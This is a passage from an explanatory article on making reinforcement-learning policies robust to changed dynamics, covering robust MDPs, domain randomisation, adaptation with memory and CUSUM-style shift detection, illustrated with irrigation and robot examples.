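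More computation does not make an ordinary planner's policies cautious. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares an ordinary planner with a robust one on three small models. The ordinary planner's policies had worst-case average rewards of −2, −1 and 0.1, while the best possible worst-case averages were 0, −0.075 and 0.4. In two of the models, the ordinary planner chose the risky option however long it ran.

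Robust planning need not take much longer than ordinary planning. Nilim and El Ghaoui report in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that planning for K candidate transition matrices takes K times the work, while certain sets of matrices derived from statistics add only a logarithmic factor. In *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets*, Asadi (2026) proved that a standard algorithm is also efficient when the set limits either the total change in the transition probabilities or the largest single change.

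The equation finds the worst case separately for each state and action, which is valid only if the dynamics for one state-action pair do not restrict those for another. Iyengar calls this property rectangularity. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) shows that essentially this property is necessary for the equation to hold for every choice of rewards and discount factor. For general sets, even calculating the worst-case return of a single policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

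Treating every state and action separately can be far too pessimistic. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, after which the agent returns to the start. The agent doesn't know which action is better. With a discount factor of 0.99, choosing at random every time guarantees an expected return of 24.9, while a policy that remembers whether its first choice worked guarantees 49.3. The robust Bellman equation above gives 0 because it allows both actions to fail. On a real farm, all actions likewise share the same climate, which a policy with memory may be able to identify.

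### How large to make the set

Nilim and El Ghaoui construct U from records of past transitions. If f(s′) is the share of past cases that led to state s′, the set contains every p for which

Σ f(s′) log[f(s′)/p(s′)] ≤ β.

The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals f and grows as p and f become more different. The designer chooses β to give the set a desired level of confidence.

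If 3 of the last 60 summers were very dry, a 95 per cent set for the probability of a very dry summer runs from about 1.3 to 12.5 per cent. Hiring the pump is worthwhile if that probability is above 10 per cent, so a robust planner hires it. With 12 very dry summers in 240 years, the observed share is the same, but the set's upper limit is about 8 per cent, so the planner does not hire the pump.

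A set of this kind covers errors in estimating the old climate. The drier climate, with a probability of 20 per cent, lies outside both sets, however carefully the designer chose the confidence level. To protect against a lasting change, the designer has to add conditions that the records don't contain, such as those from a climate projection.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that designers can also choose the set's size by testing on held-out data or by deciding how cautious they want to be, since sets with a statistical guarantee can be too cautious when data are scarce. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes limiting how far the return may fall in the worst case, say by 10 per cent. Without the pump, the farm's income falls by 13 per cent when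 the climate becomes drier, so the farm would need the pump to meet a 10 per cent limit but not a 15 per cent one.

If U is small, robust planning adds little. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that some ordinary optimal policy has a worst-case return within σH₀ of the best possible, where σ measures the size of U and H₀ is a constant of the problem. This supports the claim that fixed policies tolerate small changes, but only where H₀ is modest.

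A set that is too large can make a policy overly cautious. Suppose the farm's planner adds a third candidate, in which the river that feeds the pump always runs dry. The crop then fails with or without the pump, but the hire company refunds 30 of the 50. The farm is left with 100 if it did not hire the pump and 80 if it did. This is now the worst case for both choices, so the robust planner does not hire the pump, which leaves the farm unprotected in the drier climate, where the pump would have worked.

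*Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (2025) tested the cautious strategy on a simulated investment problem. The gap between this strategy and the best one hardly changed when the set was made moderately larger, but it grew when the set became too large.

### Guarding only against changes in the outcome

Designers can make the set smaller without weakening the protection if they know what has stayed the same. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, study single decisions in which a policy observes a case, chooses an action and receives an outcome. Either the mix of cases or the relation between a case and its outcome can change. Designers can detect a change in the mix from new data and correct for it directly. The method therefore reserves its caution for changes in the relation,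 which designers can't detect until outcomes arrive.

Their method maximises

V(π) = average over x of [min over q of the expected outcome of π(x)],

where q ranges over the outcome relations within a Kullback–Leibler divergence δ of the one in the data. Earlier methods let the mix of cases and the outcome relation shift together, so they also protect against changes that the designer knows have not happened.

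On simulated data with 19,500 records and a shift size of δ = 0.1, the worst-case value, which the new method maximises, was 0.168 for its policy and 0.062 for an earlier method's. Wang, Ren and colleagues also generated 100 random shifts of the same size and recorded each policy's lowest result. This was 0.217 for the new method and 0.202 for the earlier one, a difference of only 7 per cent. The new method also did better on records of unemployed people in France, where the policy chose between public and private counselling.

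They warn that performance depends heavily on δ and offer no rule for choosing it. The method also covers only one-step decisions, so it would not directly apply to irrigation, where watering one day affects the soil the next.

### Varying the simulator at random

Most robotics developers use domain randomisation instead of solving for the worst case. They choose which simulator settings to vary, such as friction or the mass of a robot's legs, and a range for each. At the start of every episode, the program draws a value from each range. The policy then trains as normal in the resulting simulation, usually without access to the values. Over many episodes, this maximises the average return across the draws.

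Training maximises an average, so how often each condition appears matters as well as the range of conditions. If the simulator drew the drier climate in half of the episodes, the farm would average 537.5 without the pump and 550 with it, so the policy would learn to hire the pump. If it drew the drier climate in a tenth of them, the average without the pump would be 567.5, and the policy would learn not to hire it. Including drought in the training range therefore does not guarantee that the policy will prepare for it.

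Tobin and colleagues made the method widely known in 2017, when they trained a vision system on simulated images with random textures and lighting and used it on real ones. Peng and colleagues applied the idea to physical properties in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, using a program that widened the ranges of simulated conditions as the policy improved. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the same approach to language models that use software tools, with variations such as noisy text and temporary errors.

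Starting with narrow ranges also helps the policy learn at all, since too much variation can make training diverge, according to *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In that study, the ranges start to widen only after the policy succeeds often enough.

Another approach fits the distribution of the draws to recordings from the real system. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) explains that uniform draws ignore such data, and that the known upper bound on their sim-to-real loss grows roughly with the cube of the number of candidate simulators. Fitting to recordings suits a robot whose exact friction is unknown. It could harm a policy that must work in a changing climate, because it concentrates training on past conditions.

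Trials on real robots, which are often small, show some benefit. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) describes two walking policies trained with random variation in the robot's body. One was also trained with friction varying between 0.6 and 1.0, while the other was trained with friction fixed at 1.0. On a real slippery floor, the policy trained with fixed friction fell in 3 of 10 trials and the other never fell. If both were equally likely to fall, a split this uneven would still occur about one time in five.

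A policy's score in simulation may not show whether randomisation will help on the real robot. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies trained with and without randomisation performed about equally well in the simulator. Randomising the strength of the motors' responses brought no clear benefit even on the real robot.

*AffordSim* (2026) tested the effect of varying object positions more widely in training. Several robot policies, trained by copying demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, had to put a banana on a plate. In the real-world test, the objects' positions varied within a 10 cm window. The most successful policy succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts when trained with no variation, 30 per cent with a 10 cm range, 50 per cent with 20 cm and 40 per cent with 30 cm. Each setting had only ten attempts, so the final drop amounts to one extra failure.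 But the 30 cm range needed 2,700 demonstrations, nine times as many as the 10 cm range, and brought no further gain.

### Training against an opponent

Random draws rarely produce the most harmful combination of conditions, so some developers train a second network to find it. This network applies disturbances, such as pushes to a robot, and earns a reward for lowering the policy's return. The two networks train together, and the policy learns to withstand its opponent's disturbances. Pinto and colleagues used this method, adversarial training, in 2017. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as a zero-sum game in which the policy maximises the return and the opponent chooses dynamics from U to minimise it.

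The opponent's strength needs a limit, because an opponent with unlimited force would knock over every robot and the policy would learn nothing. Training also fixes only the weaknesses that the opponent finds. For instance, after KataGo trained on the attacks that had beaten it, new opponents still won more than half of their games.

A method that protects against one kind of disturbance may not protect against others, so *RobustRLlib* (2026) tests each method both on the kind of shift it is meant to handle and on a set of shifts used for all methods.

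### Choosing environments by regret

The planner that gave up its pump because the river might run dry was minimising the wrong quantity, because no choice could have avoided most of the loss from a dry river. A planner can instead minimise the largest loss, across all the candidate dynamics, that a better policy would have avoided. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls this quantity a policy's regret.

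| Dynamics | Income without pump | Income with pump | Regret without pump | Regret with pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual climate | 575 | 550 | 0 | 25 |
| Drier climate | 500 | 550 | 50 | 0 |
| River runs dry | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Worst | 100 | 80 | 50 | 25 |

The lowest income is 100 without the pump and 80 with it, so maximising the lowest income favours doing without it. Minimising the largest regret favours hiring the pump, because the largest regret is 25 with it and 50 without it. Under this second rule, the possibility that the river runs dry no longer dominates the decision.

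Regret can also guide training. A program generates environments, estimates the policy's regret in each and trains the policy more often where the regret is high. This avoids spending time on environments that the policy has mastered or that no policy could handle. Since the best possible return is usually unknown, many programs replace regret with a substitute, such as the size of the policy's prediction errors. These errors can also be large in environments that are merely unpredictable.

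The Californian reservoir study supports this approach, because policies trained on a few high-regret projections performed about as well as those trained on the full set. In the Arizona office, selecting weather with ActivePLR also worked better than varying it at random.

Researchers can also use real failures to choose training environments. In *Fail2Progress* (2025), a robot trained on simulated data aimed at its observed failures succeeded in 86 per cent of trials, compared with 48 per cent after training on randomised data. The trained network predicted the effects of the robot's skills for a separate planner, so this was not a test of a reinforcement-learning policy. The method can also be used only after failures have occurred, which makes it closer to retraining than to preparation.

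### Noisy thermometers on a maize farm

A crop study from May 2026 used noise in training to protect policies against faulty readings. Yang (2026), in *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection*, trained policies to irrigate and fertilise simulated maize in Florida. Each day the policy received 25 readings and chose one of 25 combinations of water and nitrogen. Yang then added errors to the readings. These are the average economic scores over five training runs:

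| Readings | Standard PPO | Yang's method |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1,234 | 1,482 |
| Temperature errors of ±2 °C | 1,087 (−11.9%) | 1,432 (−3.3%) |
| Rainfall errors of ±10% | 1,146 (−7.1%) | 1,457 (−1.7%) |
| Both | 988 (−20.0%) | 1,398 (−5.6%) |

Errors in soil moisture and sunshine each reduced the standard policy's performance by less than 1 per cent. Yang therefore gave priority to errors in temperature, then rainfall, then soil moisture. The policy trained on accurate readings for 800 seasons, on growing errors for 400 and on full errors for the last 800. When the errors were present from the start, three of five training runs failed to reach a stable policy, although Yang also gives this failure rate as 23 per cent.

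These results concern sensor noise rather than a warmer climate. The maize grew in the same weather in every row of the table, and only the policy's information about it changed. In the first section's terms, noise shifts the observation mechanism, whereas warming changes the transition dynamics. The two can have opposite effects on income, since 2 °C of actual warming slightly raised the fixed policy's return in the Iowa simulations.

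Much of the standard policy's loss was probably recoverable, since the weather still allowed the same harvest. With both kinds of error, the policy scored 988, almost the same as the 984 that Yang reports for a fixed management schedule. If that schedule ignores the sensors, as its name suggests, faulty readings would not affect it, and the errors would have removed nearly all of the learned policy's advantage.

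The study does not show how much of the improvement came from noise in training. Yang's method also rewards exploring unfamiliar states, encodes the readings with a language model, and selects the best saved policies. No experiment removes only the noise. Yang attributes a score of 1,120 to removing the noise schedule, but the results table gives the same score for removing the exploration reward. The paper also reports 1,179 both for uniform noise and for a simpler exploration method. A convincing test would train the full method with and without the noise and compare the two versions on faulty readings.

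### Where the protection ends

In the South Korean study *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained walking policies for a humanoid robot 180 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg. They measured how the policies performed just outside their training ranges, and how much performance policies lost when trained on wider ranges. A policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation succeeded in 94.1 per cent of 2,048 simulated walks within its training ranges. When the tests extended most of those ranges by about 10 per cent, its success rate fell to 89.5 per cent, and failures rose from 120 to 216. The paper gives conflicting figures for how far friction changed, so the drop may reflect a larger departure than 10 per cent.

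A policy trained by another method failed only 33 times in the wider conditions, so walking was still possible in them. Cha and colleagues trained this policy by adding forces to the robot's joints and body in half of the parallel simulations, without varying friction or mass. A small neural network, with new random parameters for every episode, calculated the forces from the robot's current movements. Changes in mass or friction also alter the forces on the joints, so the policy had in effect been trained for many changes that nobody had specified.

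The new method's advantage was larger for changes that ordinary randomisation could not represent, even with wide ranges of friction and mass. When the researchers added simulated springs to the joints, the ordinary policy stopped moving forward, while the new one averaged 0.36 m/s, less than half of the commanded 0.8 m/s. On the real robot, both methods worked on the laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat, with modified feet and extra batteries, every ordinary policy fell and every policy trained with the new method stayed upright.

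### What wider training costs

Cha and colleagues also trained policies by ordinary randomisation over narrower and wider ranges, then tested them with the robot's normal settings. The error is the typical difference between the commanded and actual forward speeds.

| Training ranges | Friction and mass, relative to normal | Error in forward speed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.345 m/s |
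| Medium | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.265 m/s |

Going from the medium to the wide ranges increased the error by about a third, which the researchers attribute to more conservative behaviour. Training on the narrow ranges gave the worst results even under normal settings, probably because the policy was tested in a different simulator from the one it was trained in. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly depended on the ranges.

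The maize policy trained on a series of warmer climates and the heating policy trained on many random zones also lost a little performance in ordinary conditions and gained much more in altered ones. As with the pump, whether this training is worthwhile depends on how often the altered conditions occur.

Training for many conditions sometimes causes only a negligible loss of performance in normal ones. For linear systems with quadratic costs, *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) found that robust policies had much lower worst-case costs than ordinary ones and almost the same costs in normal conditions. Under normal settings, policies trained with Cha and colleagues' new method followed forward commands with an error of 0.134 m/s, which was more accurate than ordinary randomisation. In these cases, the choice of method or the structure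 of the problem mattered more than how cautious the policies were.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring a system's important properties as accurately as practical, then randomising what remains uncertain. It also recommends testing the policy in normal conditions and on settings left out of training. On a farm, the owner could measure how fast the soil drains, and the developers could then vary mainly the weather during training. They would still have to choose the worst drought to include, and a more severe one might require retraining.

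## Trials of adaptation during use

A policy trained on many kinds of weather has to compromise between them if it cannot tell which kind it is in. A policy with a memory can infer the kind of weather from recent observations and act differently in wet and dry years without changing its parameters. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write such a policy as π_θ(a | o, C), where a is the action, o is the latest observation, C is the context (a record of earlier observations, actions and rewards), and θ is the parameters.

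Memory helps a policy adapt only if its training environments differ. When hidden conditions vary between training episodes, a policy that responds to clues about them earns more reward than one that ignores them, so training strengthens those responses. The recurrent network in the first Iowa study had a memory, but it trained on a single year of weather, so it never had to distinguish one kind of year from another.

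### Three dry days

Suppose a simulator makes one year in five a drought year. Each day has a 90 per cent chance of being dry in a drought year and a 60 per cent chance in an ordinary one, independently of the other days. A farmer must decide whether to apply a second dose of nitrogen, which gains 60 in an ordinary year and loses 40 in a drought year. If p is the probability of a drought year, the expected gain is 60 − 100p, so the dose is worth applying when p is below 60 per cent.

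Bayes' rule updates the odds of a drought year, p/(1 − p), with each observation:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation in a drought year / chance in an ordinary year).

A dry day multiplies the odds of a drought year by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Soil loses water in any dry spell, so a fall in soil moisture is further evidence of drought only if it is unusually fast. If a fast fall occurs in 60 per cent of three-day dry spells in drought years, when the air is hotter, and in 30 per cent of those in ordinary years, it doubles the odds.

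| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability of a drought year | Expected gain from the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 20% | 40 |
| Two dry days | 0.56 | 36% | 24 |
| Three dry days | 0.84 | 46% | 14 |
| Three dry days and a fast fall in soil moisture | 1.69 | 63% | −3 |

Only the last piece of evidence changes the best action. If it rains the next day, the odds fall by a factor of four, the probability drops to 30 per cent, and fertilising pays again. Training pushes a neural policy towards the actions that are best under this calculation for the simulator's mix of years, although the policy does not do the calculation explicitly.

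The evidence also has to arrive before the decision. A farmer who had to fertilise after two dry days would have applied the dose, and could not remove the nitrogen from the soil whatever was inferred later.

### When a memory has something to add

A memory matters most when different conditions require opposite actions. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) considers a machine whose controls may be reversed, so that an action that moves it toward its goal in one condition moves it away in the other. A policy that sees only the current state must do badly in at least one condition. The paper's method, which infers the condition, had a large advantage in such tests. When the conditions differed only by small changes in mass or friction, the advantage often disappeared, because a single compromise worked in all of them.

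Sometimes the current state already reveals the hidden condition. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) measured the "predictive headroom", which is how much knowing the hidden condition improves predictions of the next state when the current state and action are already known. In one of their grids, a hidden wind pushes the agent towards a wall. The headroom was 0.87 nats, a unit of information, when averaged evenly over the grid's interior and all winds. It was only 0.08 nats in the positions the agent actually reached, mainly because the agent's drift to one side had already revealed the wind's direction. When the researchers erased this trace by moving the agent to a random cell every two steps, the headroom rose to 0.72 nats.

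Soil moisture probably works in the same way on a farm. A low reading reflects weeks of little rain, so even a policy without a memory can respond to much of a drought. But the reading alone does not show whether the soil is dry from lack of rain or because it drains quickly. A memory of recent rainfall would help the policy tell which. Smirnov and colleagues tested predictions under random actions and did not measure returns, so their results do not show how much this knowledge would add to a farm's income.

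### Rapid motor adaptation

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed rapid motor adaptation for a 12 kg four-legged robot. They first trained a walking policy in simulation using 17 numbers that a real robot would lack, including the load and its position, the strength of each motor, and the friction of the ground. An encoder network compressed these into eight numbers, which the researchers call extrinsics, and passed them to the policy. Because the encoder and policy trained together by reinforcement learning, the extrinsics came to describe how the robot should change its walk and left out physical details that made no difference to its walking.

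A second network then learned to estimate the eight numbers from the robot's last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. If a leg moves less than the policy commanded, for example, the load may be heavy or the motor weak. The simulator provided the correct values, so this was ordinary supervised learning. During this stage the robot walked using the second network's estimates, including the poor early ones, so the training data contained stumbles as well as smooth walking. On the real robot, all parameters stay fixed while the second network updates its estimate ten times a second and the policy acts a hundred times a second.

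Kumar and colleagues tested several policies in simulation, under conditions that changed about once a second and covered slightly wider ranges than in training. Loads, for instance, went up to 7 kg instead of 6.

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Given the true conditions | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation, without any estimate | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 physical quantities themselves | 56.5% |

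The policy with domain randomisation had trained on the same range of conditions but had to walk in a way that suited all of them. Estimating the conditions closed 80 per cent of the gap between this policy and the one given the actual conditions. Estimating the physical quantities directly worked worse than not estimating at all, which suggests that information about how to act is more useful to a controller than an accurate description of its surroundings.

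The real robot also handled some conditions well outside its training. It carried loads of up to 12 kg, twice the heaviest it had trained with, with a high success rate, and walked down a hiking trail's stairs in 70 per cent of trials, though it had never encountered stairs before. The indoor tests had only about five trials each. A heavier load probably requires more of the same response that the robot learned for lighter ones, and a mattress may disturb the legs much as familiar combinations of load and friction do. The robot sometimes failed after larger and more sudden disturbances, such as a drop while going downstairs. Kumar and colleagues advise that training should cover whatever the robot will encounter.

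Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Domain Randomization* that such estimators struggle with severe disturbances outside the training range. They therefore collect data from the real robot in the new conditions and retrain the policy.

### An update to a racing game

Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, trained policies to drive about 400 cars in the game Gran Turismo 7 and tested them on about 100 of the most unusual ones, such as a racing kart and a pickup truck. In March 2025 the developers changed the game's physics slightly, so the researchers could test the old policies under new transition dynamics. The table shows the share of unusual cars with which each policy completed a lap.

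| Policy | Before the update | After |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 93% | 75% |
| Recent history as an extra input | 94% | 73% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 95% | 82% |
| SPARC | 98% | 97% |
| Given the car's specifications, no memory | 93% | 91% |

SPARC is the researchers' version of rapid motor adaptation, and it trains the policy and the estimator at the same time. The researchers did not train a new policy on the updated game, but SPARC's results show that nearly all the cars were still drivable, so most of the other policies' additional failures were recoverable losses.

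Adding history to the inputs alone brought no benefit after the update. The two methods that trained an estimator to identify the car did better, but memory was not essential, since the policy given the car's specifications lost only two points without it. In another test, a simulated two-legged walker faced a range of winds twice as wide as in training, and adding history to its inputs reduced its average return from 2,496 to 1,535. Outside the training range, the history itself may differ from the network's training data and lead to worse actions.

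### How much a policy should remember

Some differences take more than half a second to detect. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on a wide variety of randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. Its memory can reach back about 18 seconds and includes earlier attempts at walking, so the policy can use evidence from a fall on its next attempt. They tested it in simulation on ten robots not in its training set and scored each robot from 0 to 1 on how far it moved towards its goal.

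| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the robot in question | 0.99 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 |
| Given the robot's dimensions, memory of about 1.3 seconds | 0.78 |
| Older type of recurrent network, same training | 0.37 |

Comparison with a policy trained on the same robot directly measures the recoverable loss, which was only 0.03 for LocoFormer without practice. The recurrent network's low score shows that the type of memory matters too. When the researchers doubled the range of physical variation used in training, LocoFormer kept improving for several seconds, while they report that earlier policies stop improving after a few hundred milliseconds.

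SPARC worked best with a memory of 50 steps, and both shorter and longer memories lowered the return. The farm example shows why the length is hard to choose. With a five-day memory, five dry days raise the probability of a drought year to 65 per cent, and further dry days cannot raise it higher because each one replaces an earlier one. A policy that remembers the whole season can become almost certain, but it retains evidence from before the weather changed. After ten wet days, it would need about 34 dry days to bring the probability back to its starting value of 20 per cent.

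That delay arises because the calculation assumes that the type of year does not change partway through. Developers can avoid it by changing the conditions during training episodes, as Kumar and colleagues did, so that the policy learns to discount old evidence. *ε-WM* (2026) measured the delay in a model that predicts how a system will move. Right after an abrupt change, the model's memory still fitted the old dynamics, but its fastest-changing part reached 90 per cent of its later fit to the new dynamics within one to five steps. Run and Ding note that many evaluations of in-context reinforcement learning test only new tasks or longer contexts. Such tests do not show whether a policy would detect a drought that begins in July after a wet spring.

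### Tasks outside the training range

Rapid motor adaptation is closely related to meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Some versions of meta-reinforcement learning adjust the policy's parameters in the new task, which counts as retraining, but others rely on memory alone. In-context reinforcement learning applies the memory-based approach to large sequence models, whose context can hold many past episodes.

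Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies from recorded data on 20 versions of each task and tested them on new versions inside and outside the training range. These are their method's average returns over six training runs:

| Simulated task | Inside the range | Outside | New values |
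|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, varying speed | 943 | 948 | Partly between trained ones |
| Walker, varying speed | 786 | 773 | Partly between trained ones |
| Walker, varying length and speed | 937 | 788 | Beyond the trained ones |
| Ant, varying direction | 756 | 411 | Beyond the trained ones |

The policies could handle values between familiar ones, but lost 16 and 46 per cent of their return when they had to extrapolate. Some of the walker's loss may be unavoidable if the new bodies are harder to control. The ant has four similar legs and should be able to run about equally well in any direction, so most of its loss was probably recoverable.

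Entirely new tasks were much harder. After training on ten kinds of task with a simulated robot arm, the same method succeeded in 83.5 per cent of attempts at those tasks but only 15 per cent of attempts at five new kinds. Training on 45 kinds raised the success rate on new tasks to 24 per cent, but the rate on the trained tasks was lower, at 58.7 per cent. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports a policy that became nearly perfect at hidden variations of a single skill in each of six tests but failed to generalise to five new manipulation tasks.

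Learning how a system moves may help a policy extrapolate. In *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025), a policy trained at low target speeds consistently outperformed rival methods at higher ones. The paper attributes this to a learned model of the dynamics, since principles of motion that hold at low speeds also hold at high ones.

### A heating controller with a model of the building

Yang and colleagues apply this idea to heating and cooling in ADAPT. Walls and furniture store heat that no sensor measures, so a room may keep warming after the controller turns up the cooling. ADAPT estimates the effect of this stored heat from the last half hour of readings in an office, or the last hour in a data centre.

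Its predictive model is a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and refines them in 20 steps into a forecast consistent with the recent readings. The forecast shows how temperatures would develop over the next 15 minutes in the office, or 30 in the data centre, if the controller repeated its last action. During training, a penalty discourages forecasts that violate a heat balance for each room:

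heat capacity × rate of temperature change = heat from other rooms + heat from outdoors + sunshine + people + heating or cooling + a small correction.

The outdoor term is proportional to the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures, a relationship that holds in any season. Yang and colleagues train the model, freeze it, and then train a reinforcement-learning controller that receives the model's forecasts.

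The trial compared ADAPT with a planner, five reinforcement-learning methods without a predictive model, and three with one. When training and testing took place in the same season, ADAPT used 138 kWh in the simulated office in summer, against 149 for the next-lowest method and 182 for the planner. In winter it used 219 kWh against 229 for the next-lowest method, and the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants was 7.6 per cent against 10.7.

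Yang and colleagues trained ADAPT's predictive model on summer data and used it in winter. Its error for room temperature was 11.6 per cent of the average, compared with 43 and 45 per cent for the two purely statistical models. Without the heat-balance penalty, ADAPT's error was 16.1 per cent. When they trained the model on winter data and used it in summer, the error was 6.8 per cent with the penalty and 9.6 per cent without it. The penalty therefore reduced the error by about 28 per cent in both cases, but most of the advantage over the statistical models came from the diffusion model itself.

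Yang and colleagues also gave the same type of controller different predictive models and tested the combinations across seasons and climates. ADAPT's model gave the best balance of energy use and comfort when the season changed. When moved from Stockholm to Arizona or the reverse, it saved more energy and kept temperatures closer to the permitted range than the rival models.

The climate test is easier than it may appear, because it used a windowless data centre heated mainly by its servers. It is also unclear from the paper whether the controller, like the predictive model, had trained only in the old conditions. Each controller trained for a million steps, equivalent to nearly ten years in the office or 28 in the data centre. If that training took place in the new climate, the test shows that a fixed model of a building remains useful there, but not that a fixed policy does.

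### A drought unlike any in the training data

In the maize studies, the policy trained on five levels of drought was tested on the same five levels, so the results don't show how it would handle a worse one. The farm example suggests what might happen. If it does not rain for 60 days, the estimated probability of a drought year reaches about 99.9 per cent after 20 days and keeps rising, although even a drought year in the simulator would produce 60 dry days in a row only about once in 560 tries. The estimate keeps rising because Bayes' rule compares only the kinds of year in the simulator, and an ordinary year would produce such a spell far less often still. The policy therefore treats the season as a familiar drought, and the estimate doesn't show that the season is new.

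This may do little harm if a worse drought simply requires a stronger version of the same response, as a heavier load did for the walking robot. If the farm should apply less nitrogen in every drought, the response to the worst drought in training will at least be in the right direction. The danger is greater when the best action reverses. In the simulated droughts, the best plan might be to save river water until the maize flowers. In a longer drought, the river might run dry before then, so the farm should use the water early, but the policy would still save it.

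Developers can add longer droughts to the simulator, and this reduces performance in other years less if the policy has a memory, because it can reserve its drought behaviour for years that look dry. But developers can add only the droughts they think of, and a policy with fixed parameters cannot learn from a failed harvest after a drought they missed.

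## Detecting a change and deciding whether to retrain

If a policy performs worse in a drought that its developers left out of the simulator, its owner has to find out whether conditions have changed permanently and whether a retrained policy would perform better. A monitoring program can help detect a change. The value of retraining depends on how much performance a new policy would recover and how often the new conditions will return.

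### Readings, prediction errors and rewards

Many monitors compare the policy's current readings with its training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the current set of readings, μ is their average in training, and Σ records how much they varied and how they varied together. For a single reading, z is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. With several readings, it also picks up odd combinations. Suppose hot days usually go with dry soil, with a correlation of −0.8. If the temperature is one standard deviation above average and soil moisture is one below, z is 1.1. If both are one standard deviation above average, z is 10, although neither reading is unusual by itself.

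Such a monitor may miss a clogged valve, because soil moisture can stay within its usual range for weeks. A model of the transition dynamics can reveal the fault. If the controller calls for 10 mm and the valve delivers 9, the probe's readings will repeatedly fall below the model's predictions. In a drought, the readings become unusual, but a model that receives the day's rain and temperature can still predict them correctly, so its errors stay small. Monitoring both the readings and the model's errors can therefore help a farmer tell whether the equipment or the weather has changed, although a drifting probe can look much like a clogged valve.

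Neither monitor would detect a new charge for leached nitrate, because the charge changes only the reward. Monitoring the reward would detect it, and the owner cares about the reward anyway. But a maize farm earns nearly all of its reward at harvest, so the monitor would get one useful figure a year, while a monitor on a building controller would get one every hour or more often.

Another option is to monitor what the policy does. One method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Liu, 2024) tests whether chance could explain the difference between a policy's recent and earlier behaviour. It can detect a change only if the policy reacts to it. Monitoring each season's total nitrogen would have missed every drought in the first Iowa study, because the fixed policy applied 180 kg regardless of rainfall.

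### Adding up small deviations

One day's reading is rarely enough to go on, so some monitors add up deviations over time. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a set of tests for monitors of this kind, include the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k).

Here eₜ is the monitored quantity, ν is its normal average, and k is an allowance for noise. The alarm goes off when g exceeds a threshold h.

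Suppose a farmer irrigates every day and monitors the shortfall, which is how much less water the probe measures than the model predicted. Normally the shortfall averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The farmer sets k to 0.5 and h to 4. On day 5 the valve starts delivering 1 mm too little.

| Day | Shortfall (mm) | Shortfall minus 0.5 | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
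| 3 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.5 |

The alarm goes off on the sixth day of the fault. No single day's shortfall would have revealed the fault, because each is below 2 mm, a level that ordinary noise exceeds about one day in 44.

A lower threshold would have brought the alarm forward but also caused more false alarms. A standard approximation for independent, normally distributed errors gives these averages:

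| Threshold h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a 1 mm fault | Days to detect a 0.5 mm fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6 | 17 |
| 4 | 338 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 938 | 10 | 38 |

Raising h from 3 to 5 cuts the rate of false alarms to about an eighth. It delays detection of the larger fault by only four days, but of the smaller one by three weeks. Real errors often persist from one day to the next, so false alarms would be more frequent than estimated here.

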